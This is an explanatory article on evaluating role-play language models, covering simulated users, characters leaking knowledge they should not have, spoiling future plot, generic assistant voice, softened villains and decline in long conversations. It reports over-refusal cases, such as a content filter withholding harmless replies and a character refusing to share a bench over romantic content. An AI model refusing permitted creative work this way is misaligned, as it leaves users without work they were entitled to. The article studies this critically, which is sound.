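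A stronger model isn't necessarily a better simulator. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old and cheap model, scored 74.7 on the index, while GPT-5 scored 72.4. Instructions based on the study's findings made one simulator worse overall, lowering its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

None of this was role-play, and the participants were acting out a customer's instructions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended social conversation. Still, a simulated passenger might write three courteous sentences about the fog and accept whatever Berit says, while a person playing the passenger might type "ok but what happened to him".

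In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the model. They had a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, reflect on 720 conversations twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. They then subtracted its average internal activity as the assistant from its average as the user, which gave a direction that represents "being the user". Pushing the model in this direction as it wrote made its messages shorter and more casual. The direction also pointed away from traits such as cooperativeness, which supports the idea that simulators slip back into the assistant's role.

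In maths tutoring, simulated students can behave differently from real ones. They misunderstood something in 3.6% of their messages, compared with 21.5% for real students, and asked clarifying questions in 75.1%, compared with 37.1%. The strongest intervention raised the simulated students' misunderstandings to 18.9%, but it also raised their mistakes to 24.7%, against real students' 9.7%. It also reduced the differences between individual users.

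Simulators are also poor at predicting when a user will leave. Jeong and colleagues took 735 real conversations and asked models at each turn whether the user would now quit. The small model picked the right turn in 4.4% of conversations, GPT 5.4 in 3.9% and Gemini 3 Flash in 10.7%. In longer conversations, the small model's internal activity also moved steadily away from the user's role. This is a problem for tests of long role-play, because the simulated user may drift out of role as well as the character being tested.

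Training a simulator on real conversations makes its wording more like that of real users. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues trained simulators on about 130,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026). They measured how closely the statistics of a simulator's text match those of human messages, where 1 is a perfect match. A mid-sized model scored 0.51 with instructions alone and 0.86 with training. Developers can also train a simulator on one person's chats to find out what that person would like.

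### Users who hold something back

Companion characters often talk to people who don't immediately say what is wrong. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of such users in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*. Each simulated user has a list of things they might say, sorted into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. Five stages of trust, called gates, determine which of these the user may reveal.

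Suppose the user has lost their job and is ashamed of it. At first they say only that it has been a long day. If the character names their feeling accurately, without judging it or rushing into advice, they may talk about how they feel. They share their most private thoughts only if the character keeps doing this and responds well to what they have already confided. If the character lectures them, they go back one stage. They are also free to say nothing, however well the character behaves.

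To test the simulator, Liu and colleagues had the same simulated people talk to a considerate companion and to one that touched their sore points. They measured how much more often the users got as far as discussing their feelings with the considerate one, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (always with the considerate one and never with the other). In English, an untrained model scored 0.14 and the trained simulator scored 0.68. The improvement depended on including invented conversations in the training. In Chinese, a simulator trained only on real conversations scored 0.08, perhaps because companions had behaved well in just 2.28% of the available rated ones.

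They then used different simulators to rank 12 companion systems. The simulator they released reproduced a published ranking almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.993. When they used GPT-5.1 with instructions instead, the ranking hardly changed, but every system's score rose by 0.521 points. A developer who changed simulators between two versions of a model could mistake such a rise for progress.

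The near-perfect correlation doesn't show that the simulator is realistic, because the published ranking came from a simulator of the same design. In a more direct test, raters tried to pick the real person's next message from two options. They chose the simulator's in 37.8% of 360 judgements, compared with the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference. Yet in a separate set of blind pairs, raters picked the simulator as more like a real person in 68.3% of judgements. The five raters belonged to the project and judged a Chinese simulator, while the ranking test used a different, English one. In real conversations, people tended to reveal deep things after a gate had opened, but the gates didn't predict how deep they would eventually go.

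### What to settle before a run

The simulated user should be the same model, with the same instructions, for every version under test. It should know only what a real user would know, which for Berit's passenger means the rumour from the inn but not the card. Repeating the test with a second simulator shows whether the ranking depends on the first. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also recommend having people repeat a small part of the test, with both easy and hard cases, to see whether the main conclusions hold.

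The number of turns depends on the failure the tester is looking for. Four or five are enough to see whether Berit sounds like herself, but a slow change in her manner may take dozens to show. Role-Play Bench uses 100 turns of self-play, in which models play both the character and the user. Longer conversations cost more to run and give the simulated user more time to drift, so testers should read the user's side as well as the character's.

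Repeating a simulation helps show how much of the difference between systems is due to chance. When Liu and colleagues reran their original simulator, changing only the random seed, at least one of the 12 systems moved one place in the ranking. In PingPong, the ten best English models scored between 4.50 and 4.65, with margins of error of 0.05 to 0.09, so 64 short conversations were too few to distinguish models with adjacent scores. Halving such a margin takes roughly four times as many conversations. Using new characters for the extra conversations is usually better than repeating the ones with Berit, because reruns of one card reveal little about performance on others.

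The rule for ending a conversation can distort the scores. Suppose the conversation stops when the user reaches their goal, and the passenger's goal is to hear about Nils. A Berit who confides at once finishes after one reply and has no time to make further mistakes, while a Berit who keeps to her card has to continue for twenty rounds. Letting the simulated user decide when to leave is more lifelike, but current simulators are bad at choosing the moment. It is safer to run every conversation to the same length, score each reply, and then work out how the result would change if the user had left at the first serious mistake.

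## Failures in portraying the character

Testers who read back their conversations keep finding the same few faults. Some, such as repetition or speaking for the user, would spoil any scene. Faults in portraying the character are harder to spot, because the reply often reads well to someone who hasn't studied the character card.

### Knowledge the character should not have

Berit could let slip at any moment that her passenger is an inspector. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) measures how often characters use information they couldn't have. In one scene, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. When a companion asks what they said, the character replies that they were talking about the mirror.

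Each scene has a twin that differs only in the secret, such as a different object in a different place. To cancel out lucky guesses, Zhang subtracted the share of replies that mentioned the twin's secret from the share that mentioned their own scene's secret. Across 11 small and medium-sized open-weight models, the difference was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 for speech it couldn't hear. Characters also used private messages they couldn't read (72 points) and actions they couldn't see (61 points).

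Misreading the scene explains little of this leakage. When Zhang asked the models separately whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly at least 87% of the time, and they leaked just as much in the scenes they got right.

Five of six proprietary models rarely leaked. GPT-6 Sol stayed at or below 1 point and Claude Opus 5.5 at or below 5.4. Claude Sonnet 5.5's leakage was 26 points in the basic language test, but only 3 with more reasoning. However, a good result in one app may not carry over to another. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene information in the prompt. With several such changes at once, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21.

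Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, found a similar gap between what models recognise and how they act, this time for facts learned in training. They asked models playing 40 characters whether the character knew of something from a later age or another story. In a separate conversation, they asked a factual question about the same thing, with "I cannot answer that question" among the five options. GPT-5.5 recognised that the topic was beyond the character's knowledge 87% of the time but declined to answer only 45% of the time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 94% and 64%.

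The recognition figures may overstate the models' ability, because the right answer to the first question was always "No". Multiple choice may also lead a model to answer when, in free conversation, it would have the character look puzzled.

Zhang plausibly suggests that the leaks come from training on fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports what the characters failed to notice. Models trained on it would have mostly learned to continue a scene from the view of someone who can see everything. In support of this, models leaked nearly the same amount whether they played the character or wrote the character's line as the scene's author.

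Telling the model that the character knows only what it could perceive helped only a little. It lowered the leak by about 20 points and also made characters withhold things they did know. Replacing hidden actions in the prompt with only what the character could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away," lowered the average leak from 61 points to zero, and characters still reported what they did know.

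The app could describe the passenger to Berit as a stranger in a good coat and give the word "inspector" only to a model that narrates the ending. The app then has to keep track of who knows what, which is easy with one secret but takes a lot of work in a long story.

A test also needs to penalise a model for refusing questions its character could answer. Otherwise, a model whose Berit claims to know nothing would get the best score. The judge's instructions in *MOA* (2025), a study of training methods for role-playing agents, set a score of 0 both for answering a question beyond the character's knowledge and for refusing one within it.

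### Behaviour from the wrong point in the story

Characters can also know too much about their own future. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model playing Harry Potter in his fifth year at school mentions his marriage to Ginny Weasley, which is still years away. The test has 10,895 questions for 14 characters from four series of novels. GPT-4o, then a leading model, gave acceptable answers to only 46% of a sample of questions about the future, although its prompt included an instruction to mention nothing later than the chosen point in the story.

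An extra step raised this to 94.5%. The model first worked out when the event in the question took place, and if it was still in the character's future, the prompt for the final answer included a warning. But accuracy on events the character had witnessed fell from 90% to 83%. The LLM judge also rated the new replies slightly lower for personality (6.02 out of 7 instead of 6.26), apparently because it favoured replies that gave information away. A developer who looked only at the personality score would therefore have chosen the version without the extra step, which revealed more future events.

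A character who reveals nothing about the future may still behave like an older or younger version of himself. *ArcANE*, from June 2026, tests for this by asking the same question at different points in a novel. In one item, a former bully gets in touch after ten years and asks Harry for help. Early in the series Harry should refuse, later he should hesitate, and by the end he should agree.

To build the test, language models read each novel chapter by chapter and recorded important events and the character's state of mind. From these records they drew up arcs, each following one change in the character through several phases, such as Harry's move from punishing people to forgiving them. Models then wrote situations with a different reference answer for each phase. For the five novels used in the main test, at least two of three human annotators accepted 205 of the 223 arcs.

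An LLM judge gives each reply three scores from 1 to 100: how well the action suits the phase, how well the reasoning suits it, and how well the action follows from the reference reasoning. A fourth score measures whether the replies change in the right direction across all the phases. It is meant to detect when a model playing Harry gives answers that are plausible for every book but hardly differ between them.

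Each cell shows two scores for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the first when it received only the character's name and the chapter, and the second with the arc up to that chapter.

| Situation | Action | Reasoning | Action follows from reasoning | Change across phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene from the novel | 61.3 → 69.5 | 60.2 → 67.7 | 53.4 → 62.8 | 56.1 → 65.1 |
| New situation in the novel's world | 54.2 → 64.2 | 54.9 → 63.6 | 46.1 → 57.0 | 45.5 → 58.2 |
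| Situation outside that world | 53.4 → 64.1 | 54.1 → 63.7 | 45.2 → 57.0 | 44.0 → 55.8 |

Overall, the arc raised the score from 52.4 to 62.4, while the next best kind of context reached 57.7. The arc also worked best for the other five models. Context in *TimeChara*'s format scored 52.1, no better than the name and chapter alone, so guarding against spoilers seems to do little to improve behaviour.

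These scores measure closeness to a reference, so they don't show how often a reader would notice something wrong. The same process produced the reference answers and the arcs given to the models, so the arcs probably look more useful than independent summaries would.

Even so, a card for a character from a long story could include a one-line hint that gives only the changing trait and the current phase. For two of the three models tested, such a hint worked almost as well as the full arc, with about a fortieth of the text.

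*ArcANE* attributes part of the problem to training that rewards consistency with a character but never contrasts the same character at different times. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on such contrasts raised its score with the arc from 50.1 to 60.4. Reinforcement learning that rewarded one phase at a time then raised it to about 68, but the score for change across phases rose according to one judge and fell according to two.

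### A generic assistant's voice

The confiding Berit knows no more than she should, but she sounds like a general-purpose assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes where this voice probably comes from. A model learns to play all kinds of characters by learning to continue all kinds of text, but developers then train it to play one in particular, the helpful AI assistant. The study compared the internal activity of several models in many roles and found that the main way the roles differed corresponded to how much they resembled the assistant.

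The assistant persona stays partly active when a model plays another character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examined four role-play personas inside a model and found that all of them kept a substantial core of the assistant's internal features, including some linked to its habits of validating the user, offering reassurance and inviting further questions. Four personas are a small sample, and a feature being active doesn't prove that it caused a particular sentence. But "Stay aboard when we land, and I'll tell you the rest?" is the kind of invitation one would expect if those habits carried over into role-play.

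The crude form of this failure, in which a character says that it is an AI model, is easy to detect, and *MOA* explicitly instructs its judge to penalise it. For subtler cases, *Persistent Personas?* (2025) compared the wording typical of a model's replies with and without a persona. As dialogues went on, the persona's wording became rarer and the model's default wording more common.

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) assigned eight models roles such as cardiologist. They used a checklist to score whether the replies showed the perspective and experience of that particular role or only a generic version of it. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 47 out of 100, GPT-5.4 averaged 68, and the best model, Qwen3.5-397B, averaged 80.

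### Softened villains

The assistant's polite manner harms the portrayal most when the character is supposed to be bad. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang et al., 2025) tested this with 800 characters from books, 200 at each of four moral levels. As in CoSER, an LLM judge rated each flaw's severity from 1 to 5. The score is 5, minus half the total severity, minus a tenth of the worst single rating, plus 0.15 for each time the character speaks. A character who speaks six times and makes one mistake of severity 4 would get 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 3.5.

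Scores averaged 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop comes between the flawed characters and the egoists, so the difficulty starts with selfishness rather than outright villainy. In dialogue of equal length, villains had roughly one more minor inconsistency per character than heroes, a modest difference that every model showed.

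In one scene from a fantasy novel, for example, Maeve, a manipulative queen, tries to charm her way into the tower of the suspicious King Erawan. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match with insults and threats, while GLM-4.6, the best of the 18 models at playing villains, wrote a tense exchange of smiles and provocations. Newer models have since replaced both, so the ranking is out of date, but it is still worth checking whether a model substitutes anger for cunning. Reasoning helped some models in FURINA but made no real difference to how well models played villains here.

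Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. Among villains' traits, models did lose the most points on hypocrisy and deceit, while the violent and impulsive Francis Begbie from *Trainspotting* was one of the easiest villains to play. But the trait figures fit this explanation less neatly than the paper suggests. Safety training hardly discourages loyalty, yet models lost about as many points on heroes' loyalty as on egoists' manipulativeness (3.43 and 3.42).

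*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, from January 2026, has better evidence on the cause. It compared 211 characters with similarly detailed cards to find out which of three properties predict a poor performance: whether the character was already well known, whether the card was divided into fields or written as continuous text, and whether the character was moral.

Immoral characters scored 0.20 to 0.35 lower than moral ones on PersonaGym's five-point scale, while fame and format changed the average by less than 0.1 in all five models. PersonaGym's average includes a toxicity score, on which a convincing villain might lose points. CoSER has no such score, but its scenes with mostly immoral characters also scored lower, by 5.9 to 9.2 points out of 100.

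The study then compared OLMo 3.1 before and after training on preference pairs. The gap between moral and immoral characters grew from 4.5 to 7.6 points. Fidelity to immoral characters fell from 13.4 to 7.0, while fidelity to moral ones rose slightly. This supports the view that training on people's preferences makes models worse at playing villains, but it can't be the whole explanation, because there was already a gap before that training. The comparison also covers only one family of models.

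The study's remedy works while the model is writing and needs no further training. Before each word, the model scores the possible next words twice, once with the full card and once with a card from which the software has removed the immoral parts. The method then adds the difference to the first score:

adjusted score = full-card score + (full-card score − cleaned-card score)

Suppose the model plays a corrupt inspector who is reaching into his pocket. With the full card, "envelope" scores 2.0 and "notebook" scores 2.2, so "notebook" is more likely. When the bribes are removed from the card, "envelope" drops to 0.5 and "notebook" stays at 2.2. The adjusted scores are 3.5 for "envelope" and 2.2 for "notebook", so the inspector is now more likely to pull out the bribe.

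Fidelity to immoral characters rose from 6.4 to 14.4 in Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 in Mistral Small. The overall gap between moral and immoral characters shrank from 6.0 to 4.5 points in Qwen3-8B and from 5.9 to 2.2 in Mistral Small. The method runs the model twice, which takes more compute. It also needs the scores of all possible next words, so it mainly suits open-weight models.

### When restraint is defensible

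A user who asks for a con man in a crime story reasonably expects him to lie. If the model refuses, or makes him bad-tempered but honest, the story fails without making anyone safer. Declining an acceptable request is called a false refusal, and some cases are plainly mistakes. In Zhang's tests, Anthropic's content filter withheld the replies to 65 of 3,936 prompts for Claude Opus 5.5, although the secrets in these scenes were things like the location of a lost glove.

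The argument for restraint is that some of what a villain says can be used outside the story. For example, a user may choose an immoral character in order to get a poison recipe. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* checked whether its remedy made such content more likely. The share of immoral characters' lines that a safety model flagged rose from 0.30% to 0.69% with Qwen3-8B and from 0.22% to 0.50% with Mistral Small.

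Those rates are low, but the models were talking only to each other, and the safety model judged one line at a time. The check couldn't show what happens when a real user steers the character towards something harmful, or when a character manipulates a lonely person for weeks.

In many scenes the two aims are compatible. A poisoner can gloat convincingly without naming the dose, and a cunning Maeve is no more dangerous than one who shouts. Cases are harder when the portrayal itself may do harm, such as a companion card for a jealous partner who wants the user to drop their friends. A company could reasonably decline to provide this even if the user asked for it. It therefore makes sense for testers to count refusals separately from softened portrayals, and for the operator to decide which refusals are failures.

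### What an assigned role changes

Many users assign a model a role, such as professor, because they want a better answer. Ji and colleagues took such requests from real chat logs and gave each task to eight models with and without the role. Both versions included the same checkable instructions, such as a fixed number of sentences or a required closing phrase. A simulated user then continued each conversation to a total of three to five turns.

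The role often made the answers more expert. Scores for depth of expertise rose by 18 to 20 points out of 100 in the four Qwen3.5 models, 11 in Gemini 3 Flash and 8 in GPT-5.4. One task was to write code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. With the words "as a data scientist" added, the answer included a warning that the large amounts of fluid normally given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. Seven of the eight models also produced more complete plans, code and documents. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed no gain in depth and produced slightly less complete work.

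Models also tended to make more unsupported specific claims when given a role. For example, a model writing a hospital guideline as a cardiologist invented a reference. The average effect was small, less than 3 points in every model, and GPT-5.4 improved slightly. The difference disappeared once Ji and colleagues controlled for length, so the role seems to add such claims mainly by making answers longer. In Qwen3.5-397B, 7.3% of the answers with a role failed the check for unsupported claims, most often because of statistics. The judge looked only for missing support and didn't verify the claims, so some may have been true.

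The loss in instruction following was much larger and affected every model. The share of prompts for which a model followed all the checkable instructions fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 78% to 58%. A program checked the answers, so the results didn't depend on a judge's taste, and the length of the answers didn't explain the fall. The fall was largest for instructions about the content of the text and smaller for those about its format.

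These were working roles, and fictional characters may behave differently. But an operator who tells the model never to mention a subject should check that it still follows that instruction once Berit's card is in the prompt.

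## Failures in long conversations and towards the user

A reply can sound exactly like Berit and still spoil the scene, for example by deciding what the passenger does. MiniMax, a Chinese company that runs the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, built its testing around faults like this. Until mid-2024 it had judged new models mainly by A/B tests, which often took a week or more. It wanted a faster method, but had no answer key to score replies against. MiniMax argues that people disagree about what makes a reply great but mostly agree about what makes one wrong. If that is true, a tester can count errors without defining a perfect reply.

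### Which errors are clear

MiniMax gives the example of a tsundere, a stock character in Japanese fiction who hides affection behind rudeness. If the user asks "Do you like me?", she could stay in character by blushing and denying it, or by coldly calling the user annoying. MiniMax considers "Yes, I really like you" an immediate failure.

That verdict is fair for her first reply. After sixty messages in which she has slowly softened, the same sentence may be what the user has been waiting for. MiniMax's test allows a character to change after enough build-up, but someone has to decide how much is enough, and readers will disagree.

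People agree most easily on errors they can check against the text. Anyone can see that a reply repeats a sentence or makes the passenger walk out. Mixed-up names and contradictions take more careful reading, but the conversation usually shows whether they occurred. Pace is much harder to judge because some users want a slow scene and others want something to happen.

*TRACE Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test from a games lab at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, provides some evidence for MiniMax's view. Seven annotators read conversations and marked whether the character had met or violated 600 specific requirements, such as keeping work and family separate. Their agreement was 0.73, where 0 is chance. This is more than twice the agreement among PingPong's annotators, who rated replies from 1 to 5, though the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

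### Role-Play Bench

MiniMax's test, Role-Play Bench, uses characters from the company's library of more than a million character and user prompts. Software and language models sorted the library into types, and people checked the result. The company then sampled 100 settings in Chinese and 100 in English, evenly across the types. Each setting is run three times for 100 turns of self-play, which makes 300 conversations per language. A turn seems to mean one message from either side, because the released conversations have 102 messages each. The character would therefore write only about fifty replies per conversation. An LLM judge scores only the character's side.

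The errors fall into three groups. These examples are invented:

| Group | Error | On the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| World | Mixed-up persons | Berit calls the passenger Nils. |
| World | Broken world rules | She steps onto the quay while the boat is in the middle of the fjord. |
| Story | Repetition | For the third time, she wipes the wheel with her sleeve and says the fog is thick. |
| Story | Stagnation | Twenty messages later, they are still discussing the fog. |
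| Interaction | Speaking for the user | "You get up, ashamed, and go out to the rail." |
| Interaction | Ignoring the user | The passenger feels sick, and Berit goes on about the gulls. |
| Interaction | Giving the user nothing to answer | Berit nods. |

The world group also covers garbled text and mixed languages, and the story group covers out-of-character replies. The interaction group includes false refusals, such as when Berit declines to share the bench because she can't take part in romantic content. Other testers group failures differently. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025), which draws partly on failures in real products, separates managing the story from everything else, including safety and following the user's instructions.

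Even interaction errors can depend on the character. Berit speaks little, so a nod may be her best answer to a question about Nils, but the test penalises replies that don't invite a response. The confiding reply would pass because it ends with a question. This criterion partly measures whether a reply keeps the user typing, which is closer to engagement than to correctness. A good writer could keep Berit in character and still invite a response by having her nod towards a light on the far shore that has just gone out.

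MiniMax's own model, M2-her, ranked first of 11 models with 84.65 out of 100, ahead of Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 at about 80.6. It led on the world and interaction groups but came fifth on stories with 79.97, behind Gemini 3 Pro's top score of 83.87. Newer models have since overtaken several of these. In scenes with several characters, models often gave a line to the wrong character, and physically impossible events were also common.

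The world group counts for half of the total, but M2-her would also have won with equal weights. Its training probably helped it more than the weighting did. MiniMax had software scan the model's training conversations for surface errors, faulty logic and repetition, and rewrite the bad passages, so M2-her learned from text that was free of many of the faults the test counts. MiniMax also reports that the test's scores correlate closely with models' performance in its apps. The company had been measuring that performance by how long people stayed and how many messages they sent, so the correlation is probably with engagement.

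### Counting the errors in ten replies

An error count needs a rule for overlaps, because one bad sentence can fit several labels. MiniMax itself lists repetition under both the world and the story. A sensible rule is that two labels count as one error if correcting the first would also remove the second. Here is the rule applied to ten invented replies:

| Reply | What Berit does | Labels | Errors |
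|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says the bench is wet | None | 0 |
| 2 | Asks whether the passenger gets seasick | None | 0 |
| 3 | Talks about gulls when the passenger asks how long the crossing takes | Ignoring the user | 1 |
| 4 | Wipes the wheel and says the fog is thick | None | 0 |
| 5 | Has the passenger put away a notebook and start to cry | Speaking for the user | 1 |
| 6 | Calls the passenger Nils | Mixed-up persons, broken world rules (Nils is dead) | 1 |
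| 7 | Steps onto the quay in the middle of the fjord | Broken world rules | 1 |
| 8 | Wipes the wheel and says the fog is thick | Repetition, stagnation, nothing to answer | 1 |
| 9 | Hands the passenger a lamp and tells them to listen for a bell | None | 0 |
| 10 | Has the passenger drop the lamp, and doesn't respond to a question about the bell | Speaking for the user, ignoring the user | 2 |

The ten replies have ten labels but seven errors, so the rate is 7/10 = 0.7 errors per reply. Using the passenger's real name would fix both problems in reply 6, so they count as one error. In reply 10, the passenger would still drop the lamp even if the question were answered, so both errors count. Six of the ten replies contain at least one error.

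The count treats a passenger suddenly bursting into tears the same as a second remark about fog. Reply 9 finally gives the passenger something to do, but it gets the same zero as reply 4. Weighting mistakes by severity would help with the first problem, but choosing the weights would bring back the disagreements that counting was meant to avoid. A rate per reply also favours short replies, which have less room for mistakes, and MiniMax optimised M2-her for brevity.

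Berit makes two errors in the first five replies and five in the last five. With so few replies, that could easily be chance, but MiniMax saw a similar pattern on a much larger scale.

### Decline over long conversations

In Role-Play Bench, the quality of most models dropped after about turn 20, while M2-her held up better. The judge reads each conversation in chunks of 20 turns, so turn 20 may just be the first point where a decline could show up. MiniMax also found that the number of turns in its apps falls sharply after turn 20, which it attributes to the novelty wearing off. These findings don't establish that people leave because the models get worse, since the first comes from self-play and the second from real users.

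Kuaishou had the same problem when training its own models. According to the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), a model trained on 15-turn conversations became significantly worse beyond 10 turns. Training on conversations of 5 to 25 turns helped, but later replies still tended to grow too long, and the model sometimes copied its earlier sentences word for word.

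Kuaishou then used reinforcement learning with three rules. A reply earned 1 point if it had the right format, contained no more than 100 characters of speech and had no sentence too similar to an earlier one, and 0 otherwise. For the larger of two models, this raised the variety score from 85 to 95 and the length score from 82 to 98.5. These gains are partly due to the test, which measures variety and length with formulas much like the rules. The score for remembering earlier facts, which no rule rewarded, fell from 82.4 to 80.5.

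*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews possible causes of the decline. One is that the card stays the same length while the conversation grows, so the rest of the text gradually outweighs it. Models' tendency to give agreeable, expected replies may also contribute. In *EvolvingWorld*, Zong, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that keeping updated records of the characters and places reduces the decline in long stories.

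Self-play may exaggerate the problem. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the view that without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever its training reinforced most. A human playing the passenger might suddenly ask Berit about the engine and end a loop that two models would continue for another fifty messages.

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested long stories without MiniMax's methods or models. One model narrates an interactive story based on a film plot, while a second plays someone who tries to break the story, for instance by accusing a character before there is any evidence. After every reply, an automatic check looks for contradictions of established facts, broken plot rules and ignored player actions. A story can last up to 100 turns but ends at the first confirmed conflict. GPT-5.2 did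 best, but only 42% of its 100 stories were still free of conflicts after 20 turns. Across the six models, 40–68% of stories had a factual conflict, and in 11–31% the model ignored what the player did.

If the risk of a contradiction were constant at about 4% per turn, 42% of stories would still get past turn 20 (0.958²⁰ ≈ 0.42), so that figure doesn't show that GPT-5.2 got worse as it went along. The average story lasted 33 turns, so those that got past turn 20 must have continued for at least another 30 on average. That is longer than a constant risk would predict, perhaps because the easier stories survived. Players will probably see a contradiction in a long story either way, so whether the model gets worse matters mainly to developers. Better handling of long texts would help with a decline, but a constant risk calls for fewer errors at every turn.

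With a cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini lasted 46 turns on average instead of 22, but 56% of its stories still had a factual conflict. When Ma and colleagues gave this model a memory system, the share of stories with broken plot rules fell from 26% to 4%, but the share with ignored player actions rose from 13% to 38%. They suspect that the memory's summaries lose details of what the player did. The stories also lasted longer, which gave the model more chances to ignore the player.

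A narrator can avoid contradictions by letting very little happen. GPT-5.2 stayed consistent for the most turns but got through the smallest share of the plot, 9.9%. DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed consistent for half as many turns and got through 15.4%.

### Parts of the card that never come up

A conversation can also look free of errors because nobody tested the character. TRACE Bench turns each character card into a checklist. A simulated user sees the list and steers an ordinary-sounding conversation towards the points that haven't come up yet. It marks each point as met or violated and records the evidence. A point marked as violated stays that way, even if the character behaves correctly afterwards.

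The researchers applied such checklists to 95 of the conversations that MiniMax had released for its own model. In 102 messages, these conversations covered 73.74% of the 1,112 points on the cards and contained 24 violations. When the steering user talked to the same model, the user covered 99.91% of the points within 65 messages and found 185 violations. MiniMax's judge had given one of the original conversations an average score of 99.5. That conversation had drifted to an old photo, and four of the nine points, including the character's mafia secrets, never came up.

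Better coverage explains only part of the difference. The model violated 2.9% of the points that came up in the original conversations and 16.7% of those that came up with the steering user. Some of the additional points may have been harder, but the steering user also deliberately tests limits. The 16.7% figure is more useful for finding faults, though 2.9% may be closer to what a casual user would notice.

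*TRACE Bench* also tests memory once in each of 200 conversations by having the user mention a fact and return to it later. GPT-5.5 passed 92% of these tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 86%, and M2-her, which ranked 13th of 26 models overall, passed 79%. The margins of error are about 4 to 6 points. Kuaishou competes with MiniMax, but its own finished model also passed 79%.

Characters rarely lost a trait they had already shown. Of 5,498 checklist points, only 5 went from met to violated with GPT-5.5 and 18 with M2-her. This is encouraging, but the steering user concentrates on untested points, so it has little reason to recheck those already tested.

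### Stories that stand still

Stagnation is among the hardest errors to judge because a quiet scene isn't necessarily dull. *RolePlot* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can identify when to move a story on. People and GPT-4o marked the replies in dialogues of 20 characters that were turning points, such as a new opportunity or a major setback. Models then had to predict, before each reply, whether it was time to advance the plot.

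The models, all now dated, matched the scriptwriter's choice about 58–65% of the time, though other moments might have worked as well. The scores are also hard to interpret because only about one in five replies in the dataset is a turning point. Unless the test questions were balanced, a model that always answered "no" would have scored about 80%.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a small classifier for each character to recognise the kind of exchange that comes before a turning point. When the classifier detects such an exchange, the software prompts the model to advance the plot. In their example, the user is drinking with Xiao Feng, a hero of Chinese fiction. Without the classifier he keeps talking about the wine, but with it he proposes that they become sworn brothers.

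To see whether this would keep users interested, they simulated 16 kinds of user. GPT-4o ended a conversation after three bad replies in a row, where "bad" meant that the character did at least one of the following:

- repeated itself
- ignored a request to advance the story or deepen the relationship
- contradicted itself
- disregarded a change in the user's emotions
- offered too little variety

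Conversations lasted 15 to 19 turns without the classifier and about 3.3 turns longer with it. Asking GPT-4o when to advance the plot added only 1.1 to 1.6 turns. But two of the five criteria nearly describe the problem the classifier was built to fix, and the judge's decisions were only 76% accurate. Real users might also leave for other reasons, or stay because they enjoy the current topic, such as wine.

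Moving too fast can be just as bad. *AdaMARP*'s (2026) rubric penalises both stagnation and skipping important developments. The rubric in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* judges pace by how the user reacts. A character gets the lowest score for repeatedly forcing the story forward, ignoring a user who pulls back, or stalling until the user has to take over. By that standard, Xiao Feng's proposal is good if the user has been hinting at friendship, but bad if they keep changing the subject.

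None of this measures whether the character is fun to talk to. Kuaishou's researchers admit their test leaves this out, although they believe being interesting often matters more to users than being accurate.

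## Using a language model as judge and checking its scores

Testing one model on MiniMax's Role-Play Bench in one language produces about 15,000 replies. A person who spent a minute on each would need 250 hours, so testers usually give the work to an LLM judge. The judge scores every reply, including those it misreads, and testers can't tell from a score alone whether it is right. They therefore have to compare some of the judge's scores with people's before they rely on the rest.

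### What to ask the judge for

Suppose the judge has Berit's card, the passenger's question about her brother, and the reply "Bench is wet". The tester could ask it to score several criteria, such as fidelity and pace. Separate scores show which quality changed between two versions of a model, but scores in the middle of the scale are vague. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of personalised AI, found that judges agreed most about 1s and 5s and least about the scores in between. A single rubric may also be more accurate than separate criteria, as RAND found when it compared methods of automatic grading.

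The tester could instead show the judge both of Berit's replies and ask which is better. This comparison can detect differences too small to change a score, but it doesn't show whether both replies were bad. Judges also seldom rate two replies as equal. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people called a tie in 22% of their ratings, while the two LLM judges did so in 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs.

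With error flags, the judge answers a narrower question, such as "Does the reply decide anything for the passenger?" People and judges agree well on questions like this. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models keep to a written description of their role, found that its judge agreed with people on 76.1% of all ratings but on 90.7% when the only question was whether there was a clear breach. But a dull reply and a brilliant one get the same result if neither contains an error.

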